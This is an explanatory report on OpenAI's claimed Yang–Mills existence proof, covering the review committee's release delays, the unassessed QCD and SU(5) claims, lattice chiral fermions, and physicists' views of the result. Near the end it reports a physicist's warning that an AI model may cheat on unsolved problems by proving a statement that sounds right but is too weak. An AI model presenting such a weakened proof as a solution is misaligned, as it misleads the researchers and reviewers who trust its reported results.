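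OpenAI's earlier results suggest the concern about mismatched theorems was reasonable. Pearl reports that readers of the Navier–Stokes proof came to worry that Lean had verified a weaker statement than the one OpenAI had first published.

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a well-known precedent for checking a proof privately after announcing it. Wiles announced the proof in June 1993, and a small group of referees found a serious gap in the manuscript. He repaired the gap with Richard Taylor more than a year later, and kept the manuscript private for much of that time despite requests to release it. But Wiles had worked on the problem for years and wanted to complete his own proof, while OpenAI said it sought no credit and regarded its proof as finished.

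### How the arguments held up

The committee found real faults, which undermine AGMAI's claim that there was no scientific reason for delay once the Lean proof was complete. Someone still had to notice that the theorem was too weak and check whether the construction could pass a stronger test.

However, the committee could have found the faults even if the files had already been public. The possible mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof was the kind of problem the committee was looking for, and readers noticed it after OpenAI had published the proof. Szeider found a similar difference between the manuscript and the Lean theorem on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also from public files.

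The delay did prevent some confusion. If OpenAI had posted everything on 26 October, critics might soon have pointed out, correctly, that its theorem did not identify the theory as Yang–Mills. Many people could then have concluded that the whole construction had failed, although it later passed the stronger tests. Waiting until 10 November allowed the committee to publish the proof and its verdict together. A prominent warning that nobody had yet checked the theorem might have achieved much of the same benefit without any delay.

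The comparison with arXiv is weaker than it looks. arXiv's moderators take a few days, whereas the committee held the Lean proof for at least fifteen and the remaining material for at least thirty. The moderators also mostly check whether a submission is suitable for the site, and its authors can publish it elsewhere in the meantime. More importantly, a routine hold usually comes before any publicity, but OpenAI announced its result before the wait began. If it had postponed the announcement until 10 November, the claim would not have been famous while its proof was unavailable, although Karch could still have objected to the choice of reviewers.

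The committee and OpenAI therefore share responsibility for the delay. The committee called it "our decision", but SecurityLab reports that OpenAI gave the physicists the power to make it. The company could have published the files itself, or waited to announce them.

The committee showed little sign of favouring the company that had chosen its chairman. It publicly criticized the theorem and the treatment of earlier work, and it designed tests that the submission could have failed. But Karch objects to companies having the power to choose, whether or not this committee was biased, and another company could choose less independent people.

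How much time researchers lost because of the delay is unclear. Outsiders do not appear to have published a full check of the Lean proof by early December, so they would probably not have completed one before 10 November even with immediate access. Fifteen days is also a short time for a problem that had been open for decades. But even a first look at the theorem and the method would have helped researchers who were deciding whether to abandon their own projects.

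The second half of the delay is harder to defend. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied with the pure theory, but Lausson and Linford reported that the prose version was still missing from the release. For a time, outsiders could check the proof by computer but could hardly read it. The prose version was more useful for understanding the argument and tracing what it took from Balaban. The committee may have wanted to compare it with the Lean version or correct its attributions first. But on 25 November it released the remaining files unchanged, so the extra wait did not produce a corrected text.

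### Why the committee stopped delaying releases

The committee ended the delays because it decided that it had no authority to impose them, although its view of the value of review before publication had not changed. In its statement of 25 November, it argued that the group that applies such a policy should not also set it, and that physicists should agree on the policy in an open discussion, preferably organized by a professional society. Until that discussion took place, the committee would release material without delay.

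The reasoning is similar to that for separating a journal from its referees. A referee who has promised a report within a month may ask for more time, but does not set the journal's limit on how long authors wait. No outside rule limited how long Gross's committee could take. It decided whether to withhold the proof, what to check and when it had checked enough, and critics had nobody else to appeal to.

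A society would also have to decide questions that the committee leaves open, including how long the fixed period lasts, who appoints the reviewers, and what happens if they have not finished when it ends. It could ask companies not to announce a result until the material is ready for release, which would remove the cause of much of the anger in October. A fixed deadline would address AGMAI's complaint about unjustified delays, but not its objection to unequal access, because a few people would still see the proof first.

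Another weakness of the committee's proposal is that it calls for a discussion "within the physics community", although much of the criticism came from mathematicians. As AGMAI had emphasized, the existence of Yang–Mills theory is a mathematical problem as well as a physical one. A physics society could write rules for its own members, but mathematicians would have little reason to accept rules they had no part in making. No society had publicly taken up the task when the committee made its proposal.

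The files the committee released on 25 November include OpenAI's larger claims, whose theorems may have the same kind of weakness as the first theorem. By releasing them, the committee accepted a risk it had tried to avoid with the pure theory. It said that the release was not an endorsement and promised to publish its assessments when they were ready. It will treat any further material from OpenAI the same way.

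This arrangement is close to what Karch suggested a month earlier, with the proof open to everyone while a group of experts works to explain it. It also warns readers about unchecked claims, which was one of the committee's main reasons for the original delay.

### Reviewing other people's work

The committee offered to review other work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory as time permits, but could not promise to review every submission.

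Because the authors keep control of their work, the committee can assess it but cannot delay its publication as it delayed access to OpenAI's proof. The committee had said that its policy should be one it could apply to anyone, but it could withhold material only because OpenAI had handed over control.

The offer partly answers the complaint that rival researchers were at a disadvantage, because they can now ask the same physicists for a public judgment. They may still get less attention, since OpenAI's proof was the committee's main task for at least two weeks, while other submissions have to compete for time with the rest of OpenAI's material. While OpenAI's proof was secret, the author of a competing construction would have had to show it to reviewers who knew OpenAI's method, without being able to see that method. The release of 25 November removed that imbalance, at least for the material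 the committee had received.

To help people understand the new results, the committee intends to organize meetings, initially for its extended group and eventually for the wider community.

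## The claims about quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model

The QCD and Standard Model results that OpenAI announced would come much closer to describing the real world than pure Yang–Mills theory does, but Gross's committee had not assessed them when it released the files on 25 November.

### How quarks enter the average

No two quarks can occupy the same state. To build this rule into the average over fields, physicists describe quarks with Grassmann variables, symbols that change sign when two of them trade places, so that $\eta\chi=-\chi\eta$. The square of any such variable is zero, and a power series in one of them stops after the linear term. Integration over Grassmann variables is a formal rule that picks out the coefficient of their product. For a pair of variables with a mass term $m$, it gives

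$$\int d\bar\eta\,d\eta\;e^{-m\bar\eta\eta}=\int d\bar\eta\,d\eta\,(1-m\bar\eta\eta)=m .$$

With many variables and a matrix in place of $m$, the result is the determinant of the matrix. In QCD the matrix is $D(A)+m_f$, where the Dirac operator $D(A)$ describes how a quark moves through the gluon field $A$, and $m_f$ is the mass of quark type $f$. For an observable built from gluons, the average becomes

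$$\langle O\rangle=\frac1Z\int O(A)\,e^{-S(A)}\prod_f\det\big(D(A)+m_f\big)\,\mathcal DA .$$

The nonzero eigenvalues of $D(A)$ come in pairs $\pm i\lambda$, and each pair contributes $(m_f+i\lambda)(m_f-i\lambda)=m_f^2+\lambda^2$. The determinant is therefore positive for any positive mass, so the weights still act like probabilities, and computers can sample them.

Quarks make a rigorous construction harder because the quark determinant depends on the gluon field everywhere at once, whereas Wilson's action is a sum over small squares. A heavy quark's influence extends only about $1/m_f$, but a massless quark's influence fades only as a power of the distance. However, quarks don't create a large-field problem of their own, because a Grassmann variable has no size.

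### Which version of QCD?

Because quarks screen the color charge, the one-loop formula for SU($N$) with $n_f$ types of quark becomes

$$\frac1{g^2}=\frac{11N-2n_f}{24\pi^2}\,\ln\frac1{a\Lambda}.$$

For SU(3) the numerator is $33-2n_f$, which is positive only if $n_f$ is below 16.5. The last column of the table gives the number of times one must halve the lattice spacing to reduce $g^2$ from 1 to ½.

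| Types of quark | $33-2n_f$ | Halvings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 10 |
| 6 | 21 | 16 |
| 16 | 1 | about 340 |
| 17 | −1 | $g^2$ grows instead |

The number of quark types also changes how the theory behaves at large distances. With 16 types of massless quark, calculations at the next order of approximation suggest that $g^2$ stops growing at about 0.52, however far apart the quarks are. Such a theory interacts and is asymptotically free, but it should have no confinement and no protons. It might be easier to construct than real QCD, since the coupling never becomes strong.

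An existence theorem for QCD therefore has to specify the number of quark types, the range of quark masses it covers, and whether the construction works in infinite volume or only in a box. Nature has six quark types, with masses from about 2 MeV to 173 GeV. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues give none of these details for OpenAI's result. They mention "various Lean proofs" among the files, but do not say whether any of them covers QCD.

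Even a valid Lean proof could have the weakness that the committee found in OpenAI's first theorem. If a theorem asserts only that there is a quantum theory containing SU(3) gauge fields and six quark fields, then pure Yang–Mills theory alongside six free quarks, which do not interact with the gauge fields, would satisfy it. The short-distance test for the squared curvature can distinguish this theory from real QCD. At very short distances, $g^2$ is larger in real QCD by a factor of $33/21$, so the correlation function, which is proportional to $g^4$, is about 2.5 times larger.

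### Chiral fermions

The Standard Model adds a different difficulty because its matter particles are chiral fermions, which means that the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed ones. A massless particle is left-handed if its spin points against its direction of motion, and right-handed if the two point the same way. Gluons act equally on both kinds of quark, but the weak force acts only on left-handed particles and right-handed antiparticles.

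A mass term converts left-handed particles into right-handed ones. Gauge symmetry allows this in QCD, because both carry the same color charge. It forbids this in the Standard Model, because only the left-handed particles carry weak charge. Quarks and electrons get their masses from the Higgs field instead.

Chirality also affects the determinant. The Dirac operator for left-handed particles alone turns left-handed fields into right-handed ones, so its eigenvalues no longer pair up to give a positive number. Witten (2026) explains in *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* that the absolute value of the determinant is easy to define, but its phase is subtle. For most choices of matter, every definition of the phase changes under some gauge transformation. Physicists call this an anomaly, and it makes the theory inconsistent.

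In the Standard Model the anomalies cancel. One condition is that the cubes of the particles' hypercharges (their charges under the U(1) group) add up to zero. To do the sum, count each right-handed particle as its left-handed antiparticle. One generation then contains six left-handed quark states, three antiparticles of the up quark, three of the down quark, the electron and neutrino, and the positron:

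$$6\left(\tfrac16\right)^3+3\left(-\tfrac23\right)^3+3\left(\tfrac13\right)^3+2\left(-\tfrac12\right)^3+1^3=0 .$$

#### The doubling problem

On a lattice, chiral particles tend to acquire partners of the opposite handedness. The natural way to write the derivative of a field $\psi$ at a site $x$ is $\big(\psi(x+a)-\psi(x-a)\big)/2a$. This is zero for a constant field, as it should be, but it is also zero for a field that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ from site to site, because the two neighbours of any site have the same value. Taking this derivative multiplies a wave of momentum $p$ by $i\sin(ap)/a$, which vanishes at $p=\pi/a$ as well as at $p=0$.

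The alternating wave behaves like a second light particle. In four dimensions each component of the momentum can be near 0 or $\pi/a$, so one particle becomes sixteen. The sine slopes downward at $\pi/a$, so each component near $\pi/a$ reverses the handedness, which makes eight particles left-handed and eight right-handed. All sixteen carry the same charges, so the theory is no longer chiral. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved in 1981 that no simple change to the derivative avoids this.

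Wilson's remedy adds $\sum_\mu(1-\cos ap_\mu)/a$ to the lattice Dirac operator. If $n$ components of the momentum equal $\pi/a$, this term gives the unwanted particle a mass of $2n/a$, which removes it from the continuum limit. QCD simulations can use this method, but in the Standard Model the added term breaks gauge symmetry, as any other mass term would.

Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a better operator in the 1990s. Craig (2026), in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions*, writes it in terms of Wilson's operator $D_W$ and the matrix $\gamma_5$, which equals $+1$ on one handedness and $-1$ on the other:

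$$D=\frac1a\big(1+\gamma_5\,\mathrm{sign}\,H\big),\qquad H=\gamma_5(aD_W-1).$$

For the sixteen candidates in the free theory, $aD_W-1$ is $2n-1$. This is negative for the physical particle, where $n=0$, so $\mathrm{sign}\,H=-\gamma_5$ and $D=0$. It is positive for the other fifteen, so $D=2/a$ and they are heavy. The operator has an exact form of chiral symmetry at any lattice spacing, but the definition of "left-handed" depends on the gauge field. The set of fermion fields to integrate over therefore changes with the gauge field, and nothing fixes the phase of the integral from one gauge field to the next.

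### Why the Standard Model needs a completion

The Standard Model's SU(3) and SU(2) couplings weaken at short distances, but its U(1) coupling grows. At the distance that corresponds to the mass of the Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force, the inverse square of the U(1) coupling is about 7.8. Each halving of the distance reduces this value by about 0.06, so after about 130 halvings it reaches zero and the coupling becomes infinite. This has no practical consequences, because gravity should become important after about 57 halvings, but a continuum theory has to make sense at every distance.

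The Higgs field is also a problem. Its self-interaction is a $\varphi^4$ term, and Aizenman and Duminil-Copin proved that the simplest theory with such a term becomes free in the continuum limit. In the Standard Model, the heavy top quark lowers the Higgs self-coupling at short distances. Extrapolations from the measured masses suggest that the coupling becomes slightly negative, which could make the vacuum unstable.

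A completion has to avoid both problems. The best-known candidate is the SU(5) theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974. SU(5) acts on five dimensions, three of which correspond to the colors of the strong force and two to the weak force. U(1) becomes part of the same non-commuting group, so it no longer has a separate coupling that can grow.

The fifteen particle states of one generation fit exactly into two families on which SU(5) acts. The family $\bar{\mathbf5}$ holds the electron, the neutrino and the down antiquark in its three colors, and $\mathbf{10}$ holds the other ten states. The charges in each family must add to zero. An electron has charge −1 and a neutrino has none, so each of the three antiquarks must have charge 1/3, as experiments confirm. With $n_g$ generations, the numerator in the one-loop formula is $55-4n_g$, so the SU(5) theory is asymptotically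 free with up to thirteen generations.

This theory has 24 gauge fields, twelve more than the Standard Model. To match observation, one Higgs field must make the extra twelve extremely heavy, and another must give masses to the W and Z bosons. Experiments rule out the simplest version because it predicts that protons decay too quickly. A mathematical construction of it could still be a completion, but it would have to reproduce the Standard Model's known particles and forces at ordinary distances.

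### The SU(5) construction and the objection to it

In a Mastodon post on 25 November, the day of the release, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an unnamed critic of the released chiral material. According to the critic, the material constructs an SU(5) gauge theory with no Higgs field and no symmetry breaking, either from SU(5) to the Standard Model's groups or within the electroweak force. The critic concludes that the construction "definitely has nothing to do with the Standard Model" and calls OpenAI's phrase "a unified completion of the Standard Model" fraudulent.

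If the critic has described the files correctly, most of the objection is right. In an SU(5) theory with unbroken symmetry, the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are one force, all 24 gauge fields are alike, and nothing distinguishes a quark from an electron. Such a theory would be hard to call a completion of the Standard Model, because it does not reduce to that model at any distance scale.

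A symmetry can sometimes break without a Higgs field, if the gauge force itself binds particles into a condensate that does the same job. But this is unlikely to produce the Standard Model here. Consider the theory with one generation. It has a leftover symmetry that gives each particle in the $\mathbf{10}$ a charge of 1 and each one in the $\bar{\mathbf5}$ a charge of −3. The cubes of these charges add up to

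$$10\cdot1^3+5\cdot(-3)^3=-125 .$$

Gerard 't Hooft showed that the massless particles at large distances must reproduce this number if the symmetry survives. A single composite particle made of one member of the $\mathbf{10}$ and two of the $\bar{\mathbf5}$ has charge $1-3-3=-5$, and $(-5)^3=-125$, which matches. In 1980 Savas Dimopoulos, Stuart Raby and Leonard Susskind therefore suggested that such a theory could confine everything and leave one massless particle. A world described by that theory would have no light, electrons or atoms.

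Could OpenAI add the missing Higgs fields later? This would be much more than a technicality, because their self-couplings must also go to zero at short distances. Let $t$ be the logarithm of the inverse distance. In a simplified one-loop model with a gauge coupling $g$ and a single self-coupling $\lambda$,

$$\frac{dg^2}{dt}=-\beta g^4,\qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt}=A\lambda^2-B\lambda g^2+Cg^4 ,$$

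where $\beta$, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the particles in the theory. If $\lambda$ is to shrink in step with $g^2$, the ratio $k=\lambda/g^2$ must settle at a value satisfying

$$Ak^2-(B-\beta)k+C=0 .$$

This equation has a positive solution only if $B-\beta\ge2\sqrt{AC}$. Only some theories satisfy this condition, so a proof for a theory without a Higgs field doesn't guarantee that a proof exists when the field is included.

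Saying that the theory has "nothing to do with" the Standard Model is an overstatement. If it contains the $\mathbf{10}$ and the $\bar{\mathbf5}$, it has the Standard Model's chiral matter, and a rigorous continuum construction of any interacting chiral gauge theory in four dimensions would be a major result. "Fraudulent" also implies intent to deceive, which a misleading label alone cannot prove. "A chiral SU(5) gauge theory" would have been a more accurate description.

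Neither OpenAI nor the committee appears to have replied to the objection by early December. The committee's statement, released on the same day as the Mastodon post, does not discuss the Higgs field.

#### Unassessed files

On 3 November Douglas and colleagues were still working on the pure theory, so they had little time for the larger claims before they released the files three weeks later. They attached the problems they knew of to the individual items, but their statement does not list these problems. It is unclear from the statement whether the missing Higgs field is one of them, or whether any of them affect the proofs' validity.

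The approval of the pure Yang–Mills proof is only limited evidence for the claims about QCD and the Standard Model, because QCD requires additional estimates for the fermion determinant, and a chiral theory such as the Standard Model also requires a consistent definition of the determinant's phase.

### Craig's lattice definition

In October, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, posted a paper from separate OpenAI work that addresses the phase problem. He had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every case he needed, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). GPT-6 Astra led the work on the detailed proof. Craig and his colleagues also proposed tests, including checks in Lean, and had Astra carry them out.

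Martin Lüscher had solved the problem for U(1) theories in the late 1990s. He allowed only "admissible" gauge fields, for which every plaquette matrix is close to the identity, and fixed the phase by gradually shrinking the gauge potential to zero. This also shrinks the curvature in a U(1) theory, but it may not in a non-commuting theory, where the curvature has one part linear in the potential and another quadratic in it. For example, if the two parts are 1 and −1, the curvature starts at zero, but multiplying the potential by $s$ changes it to $s-s^2$, which is ¼ at $s=1/2$. A field that starts out admissible may therefore become inadmissible as the potential shrinks.

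Craig makes the lattice finer instead of making the field smaller. His method has four main steps:

1. Reconstruct a smooth gauge field from the matrices on the original links.
2. Read off the matrices that this smooth field gives on lattices with a third of the spacing, a ninth, and so on.
3. Compare the definitions of "left-handed" on each pair of successive lattices, and add up the contributions to the phase. The sum converges because the differences shrink.
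4. Check that the phase returns to its starting value around every closed loop of gauge fields, so that it depends only on the gauge field and not on the route taken to it.

He does this first for SU(5) with the $\mathbf{10}$ and the $\bar{\mathbf5}$, using SU(5) only as a mathematical tool, and then restricts the gauge fields to the Standard Model's groups. The Standard Model's gauge group could have any of four global forms, which differ in ways that don't affect ordinary calculations, and the construction covers all four. Witten explains that SU(5) is convenient because the usual anomalies cancel in it and the group's topology rules out any others, so the Standard Model's matter is also free of all anomalies.

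OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice* constructs a well-defined, gauge-invariant integral over chiral fermions on a finite periodic lattice. Craig calls it a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model, and the paper's title is similarly modest. The paper does not take the continuum limit. That limit may not exist for the Standard Model, because the U(1) coupling grows at short distances, so a lattice with a tiny but fixed spacing may be the best definition possible. The Higgs field is comparatively easy to add to the lattice, since scalar fields have no doubling problem.

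Craig's proposal includes the Standard Model's gauge groups and matter but has no continuum limit, whereas OpenAI claims a continuum SU(5) theory that apparently never reduces to the Standard Model.

Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* (2026) calls Craig's paper a modest advance over Lüscher's work, still far from a full definition in the continuum. Woit thought physicists had abandoned this approach for good reason and that pursuing it with AI was unlikely to produce anything interesting. Witten was more positive, writing in November that Craig "overcame the difficulties" that had limited earlier attempts. Witten published a simpler variant within weeks of Craig's paper, and a physicist named Hsu independently proposed the same one.

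This variant reconstructs the smooth gauge field as Craig does, but it also places the fermions in continuous space-time, which avoids fermion doubling. The phase comes from a Dirac operator in a five-dimensional space whose boundary is four-dimensional space-time. Many five-dimensional spaces have the same boundary, and they all give the same phase exactly when the theory has no anomalies. The method works for any compact gauge group and any anomaly-free set of fermions.

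Witten also argues that restricting the lattice to admissible fields should make no difference in the continuum limit, because plaquette matrices typically differ from the identity by about $g$, which becomes small on a fine lattice. This argument relies on asymptotic freedom, so it applies to SU(5) but not to the Standard Model's U(1) group.

Neither version makes simulations of the weak force practical. A computer could evaluate the integral in principle, but the usual method, random sampling, needs positive weights, and chiral fermions give complex weights that largely cancel. If the average phase in a box is $e^{-20}$, a simulation needs roughly $e^{40}$, or $10^{17}$, samples to distinguish the signal from the noise, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the box.

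## What physicists think the result is worth

By DoNews' count, four Nobel Prizes in physics rest on Yang–Mills theory. They honoured the unification of the electromagnetic and weak forces (1979), work on the quantum structure of the unified theory (1999), asymptotic freedom (2004) and the Higgs mechanism (2013). Physicists did all this without a proof that the theory exists. Matt von Hippel, the physicist who writes 4gravitons, recalls that people saw the existence problem as "too difficult and not particularly urgent", and a poor choice for anyone who wanted a career. (Von Hippel has also written for the science blog of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, as he mentions in *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong* (2026).)

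### Predictions that physicists already had

OpenAI's proof does not change any number that physicists compare with experiments. The proton's mass is one example. The masses of its three quarks add up to about 9 MeV, 1% of the proton's 938 MeV. The rest comes from the motion and interaction of quarks and gluons, which therefore also supply most of the mass of a human body, as Antipov points out. An expansion in powers of $g$ does not work well for calculating the proton's mass, but lattice calculations already explain it from first principles, according to Newsroom America's summary of a post by Craig.

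Such a calculation tracks the correlation function of an observable that can produce a proton. At large times the function falls like $e^{-Mt}$, where $M$ is the proton's mass, so it shrinks by a factor of $e^{Ma}` over each lattice step of length $a$. If the spacing is 0.1 femtometres and the function falls by a factor of 1.61 per step, then $Ma=\ln 1.61\approx0.476$ and $M$ is about 4.76 inverse femtometres. One inverse femtometre corresponds to 197 MeV, so the mass is about 940 MeV.

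The computer produces masses only in units of the lattice spacing. Physicists therefore use a few measured masses to fix the spacing and the quark masses, and then predict everything else. In 2008 a collaboration that included Zoltan Fodor and Christian Hoelbling did this with the masses of the pion, the kaon and the Ξ, a heavier relative of the proton. The table shows some of the masses they predicted.

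| Particle | Calculated mass (MeV) | Measured mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Rho meson | 775 ± 32 | 775 |
| Proton and neutron (average) | 936 ± 33 | 939 |
| Lambda | 1,114 ± 16 | 1,116 |
| Omega | 1,676 ± 25 | 1,672 |

Later calculations were accurate enough to include electromagnetism and the difference between up and down quarks. In 2015 Fodor and others found that the neutron should be heavier than the proton by 1.5 ± 0.3 MeV. The measured difference is 1.3 MeV.

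### What a rigorous definition adds

These results rely on an extrapolation to zero lattice spacing. For example, a simulation might give a proton mass of 980 MeV at a spacing of 0.12 femtometres and 950 MeV at 0.06. If the error is proportional to the square of the spacing, halving the spacing divides the error by four. Since the two masses differ by 30 MeV, the errors must then be 40 and 10 MeV, and the extrapolated mass is 940 MeV.

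This assumes that the limit exists and that the error shrinks in the expected way. Physicists have good theoretical reasons for both assumptions and test them with additional spacings, but results at a few spacings cannot prove anything about a limit. A rigorous construction can prove that the limit exists. To put an error bar on the 940 MeV, it would also have to show how close the lattice result at 0.06 femtometres is to the limit, and the constants in such proofs are usually far too large to give a useful error bar. In any case, the theory that Gross's committee approved contains no quarks and therefore no protons. A theorem that supports the masses in the table would have to come from OpenAI's work on QCD, which has not been assessed.

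Von Hippel sees a use for rigour in rare, controversial cases where sceptics might accept nothing less than a proof.

The Higgs field shows how an existence question can affect physics. In the 1980s, physicists used the fact that $\varphi^4$ theory becomes free in the continuum limit to work out how heavy the Higgs particle could be. Its mass is $m=v\sqrt{2\lambda}$, where $v$ is 246 GeV and $\lambda$ is the self-coupling. If the theory holds down to a distance $R$ times shorter than the one that corresponds to $m$, the one-loop formula gives

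$$\lambda\le\frac{2\pi^2}{3\ln R}.$$

With $R=10$, $\lambda$ is at most 2.9 and the Higgs mass is at most about 590 GeV. Lattice simulations gave a similar limit. The Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, has a mass of 125 GeV, well below these limits.

OpenAI's proof that pure Yang–Mills theory exists as an interacting continuum theory rules out the possibility that the theory is valid only down to some shortest distance. Few physicists expected such a limit, because the theory is asymptotically free.

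### Can anyone understand the proof?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that mathematics becomes useful when people understand it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October. But he has "no doubt" that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some of practical value. If the same holds for the Yang–Mills proof, much of its value depends on whether people can extract its ideas.

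Outsiders had access to the proof's 1,147 pages of prose only from 25 November, and by early December they had barely begun reading. At ten pages a day, which is fast for this kind of mathematics, they would need almost four months to finish. The committee had the material earlier, but SecurityLab reported that its members did not fully understand the Lean code, even with Astra's help.

Mathematicians have had a proof of this kind before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer check almost two thousand arrangements of regions. A later version in the proof assistant Coq removed any serious doubt about the theorem. Fifty years on, nobody has a proof that a person could check without a computer, and the long list of cases does little to explain why four colours are enough.

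The Yang–Mills proof may be easier to learn from. It is written in prose as well as code, and it builds partly on Balaban's methods, which specialists already know, so they can look for where the argument goes beyond his papers. Douglas and colleagues plan meetings to help people understand the proof. Their review of attribution should also help, because tracing each step to its source would show which steps are new. A good exposition might first carry out the new steps for a simpler theory, as Dimock did when he explained Balaban's method with a scalar field.

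Yang-Hui He, who works on AI and mathematics at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, is more enthusiastic about machine-checked mathematics. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), he calls 2026 perhaps the most dramatic year in mathematics since Euclid. He says mathematicians now trust a proof that compiles with Lean's main library at least as much as the strictest peer review, provided the code faithfully represents the problem, which was the committee's main concern. He jokes that only logicians have read *Principia Mathematica*, an early twentieth-century attempt to derive mathematics from axioms. A formal proof can be important even if hardly anyone reads it, but then other people have to explain its ideas.

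#### Help from AI models

AI models could do some of the explaining. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru. Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of less than $3 per correct answer. Its initial score was closer to 90% because subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions made several correct answers look wrong.

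Andreas Karch, who had criticized OpenAI's choice of reviewers, wrote one of those faulty solutions. He now gives Astra one of his old papers a day to check, and it finds something to comment on in almost every one. (OpenAI gives him a free subscription.)

These results are a reason to take Astra's explanations of the Yang–Mills code seriously. But Raju's problems have definite answers that experts can compare with their own, and nobody has an independent account of the 1,147 pages to compare the explanations with. Readers can test an explanation by using it to make a prediction, such as which estimate fails if they change an assumption, and checking that prediction in Lean.

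### A way to the mass gap?

Von Hippel describes existence as "just the first step" in the Millennium problem, which also requires a proof that the theory has a mass gap. OpenAI's proof apparently lacks the bound on the gap that Jaffe and Witten had hoped would help with both parts.

The proof gives the theory a Hamiltonian, so the mass gap is now a precise question about whether that Hamiltonian has positive energies arbitrarily close to zero. If the proof also controls the averaging steps up to a fixed physical length, as Balaban's method does in a box, physicists could study the gap on a coarse lattice without analyzing shorter distances again.

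In the 1980s Roland Dobrushin and Senya Shlosman showed that for such lattice problems, a test in one finite box can be enough to prove that correlations decay exponentially in infinite volume. For a box with $\ell$ sites on each side, one changes the field at a single site just outside, keeps the other outside fields fixed, and adds up the effects on all the sites inside. Roughly speaking, correlations decay exponentially if the sums for all the outside sites total less than the number of sites in the box.

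A four-dimensional box has eight faces with $\ell^3$ sites each. Suppose each outside site has a total effect of at most 2, where 1 means complete control over a single site. The condition is then

$$2\times 8\,\ell^3<\ell^4,$$

so $\ell=17$ would be enough. Such a box has 83,521 sites and, for SU(3), about 2.7 million variables. The mass gap would follow from a bound on integrals over finitely many variables.

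This would still be very hard to do. The bound must hold for every possible field outside the box, including extremely unlikely ones. Random sampling can estimate integrals of this size but cannot prove a bound on them. The averaged theory also has weak interactions between distant sites, which the simple version of the test does not allow. The committee mentioned no work on the gap in its statements of 3 and 25 November.

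#### Confinement and other theories

Confinement is a separate question. One cannot simply ask whether Wilson loops obey an area law, because their averages vanish in the continuum limit. Michael Creutz found a combination in which the factor responsible, which depends on the loop's length, cancels. Let $W(R,T)$ be the average around an $R\times T$ rectangle, measured in lattice steps, and let

$$\chi=-\ln\frac{W(R,T)\,W(R-1,T-1)}{W(R,T-1)\,W(R-1,T)} .$$

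If $W(R,T)=e^{-\sigma RT-\mu(R+T)}$, the terms with $\mu$ cancel and $\chi=\sigma$, the string tension in lattice units. Proving confinement in this sense requires showing that $\chi$ divided by the area of a plaquette stays above a positive bound for large loops as the lattice spacing goes to zero, which an existence proof does not show.

OpenAI's methods may be more useful for studying other theories at short distances. Pure Yang–Mills theory in three dimensions is a natural test, since its coupling weakens much faster at those distances than in four dimensions. As of early December, specialists in confinement do not appear to have published their views on the proof.

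AI could also attract more people to the remaining problems. Von Hippel points out that famous problems are more tempting when people no longer have to spend a career becoming the right kind of expert. But he warns that an AI model is more likely to cheat when it works on a problem it cannot yet solve. For the mass gap, a model might prove a statement that sounds right but is too weak. Von Hippel also hears from readers who believe they have made a breakthrough with AI but have been turned down by journals or moderators. Specialists who could be working on the gap may have to spend more time checking such claims.

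### Verdicts and headlines

Some sceptics dismissed the announcement altogether. On 31 October, Christoph Schiller, who runs the physics education project Motion Mountain, published a post titled *How to destroy AI credibility with the Yang-Mills millennium problem* (2026). Its subtitle is about reducing an AI company's value with a press release. Outsiders could not see any of the proof until ten days later, and it then passed the committee's tests.

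A critic quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) called OpenAI's work a "publicity stunt" after looking at the released files. This is a reasonable complaint about how OpenAI promoted its SU(5) theory, which apparently lacks the Higgs field needed to recover the Standard Model. But it is too harsh a verdict on the whole result, because the pure Yang–Mills proof solves a problem that had been open for decades.

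Press reports both overstated and understated the result. On 27 October, the day after the announcement, DoNews wrote that the model had produced a grand unified theory that describes the Standard Model at very small scales. The committee had not assessed this claim.

DoNews also presented the proof as an answer to Yang's old worry about massless charged particles, but added that OpenAI had answered only half of the question. The unsolved half is the mass-gap problem, which includes showing that the pure quantum theory has no massless particles.

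SecurityLab was more careful about the prize in its headline of 12 November, which described the machine as closer to solving a million-dollar problem. The line below it said that nobody could fully make sense of the proof, but the first files had appeared only two days earlier.
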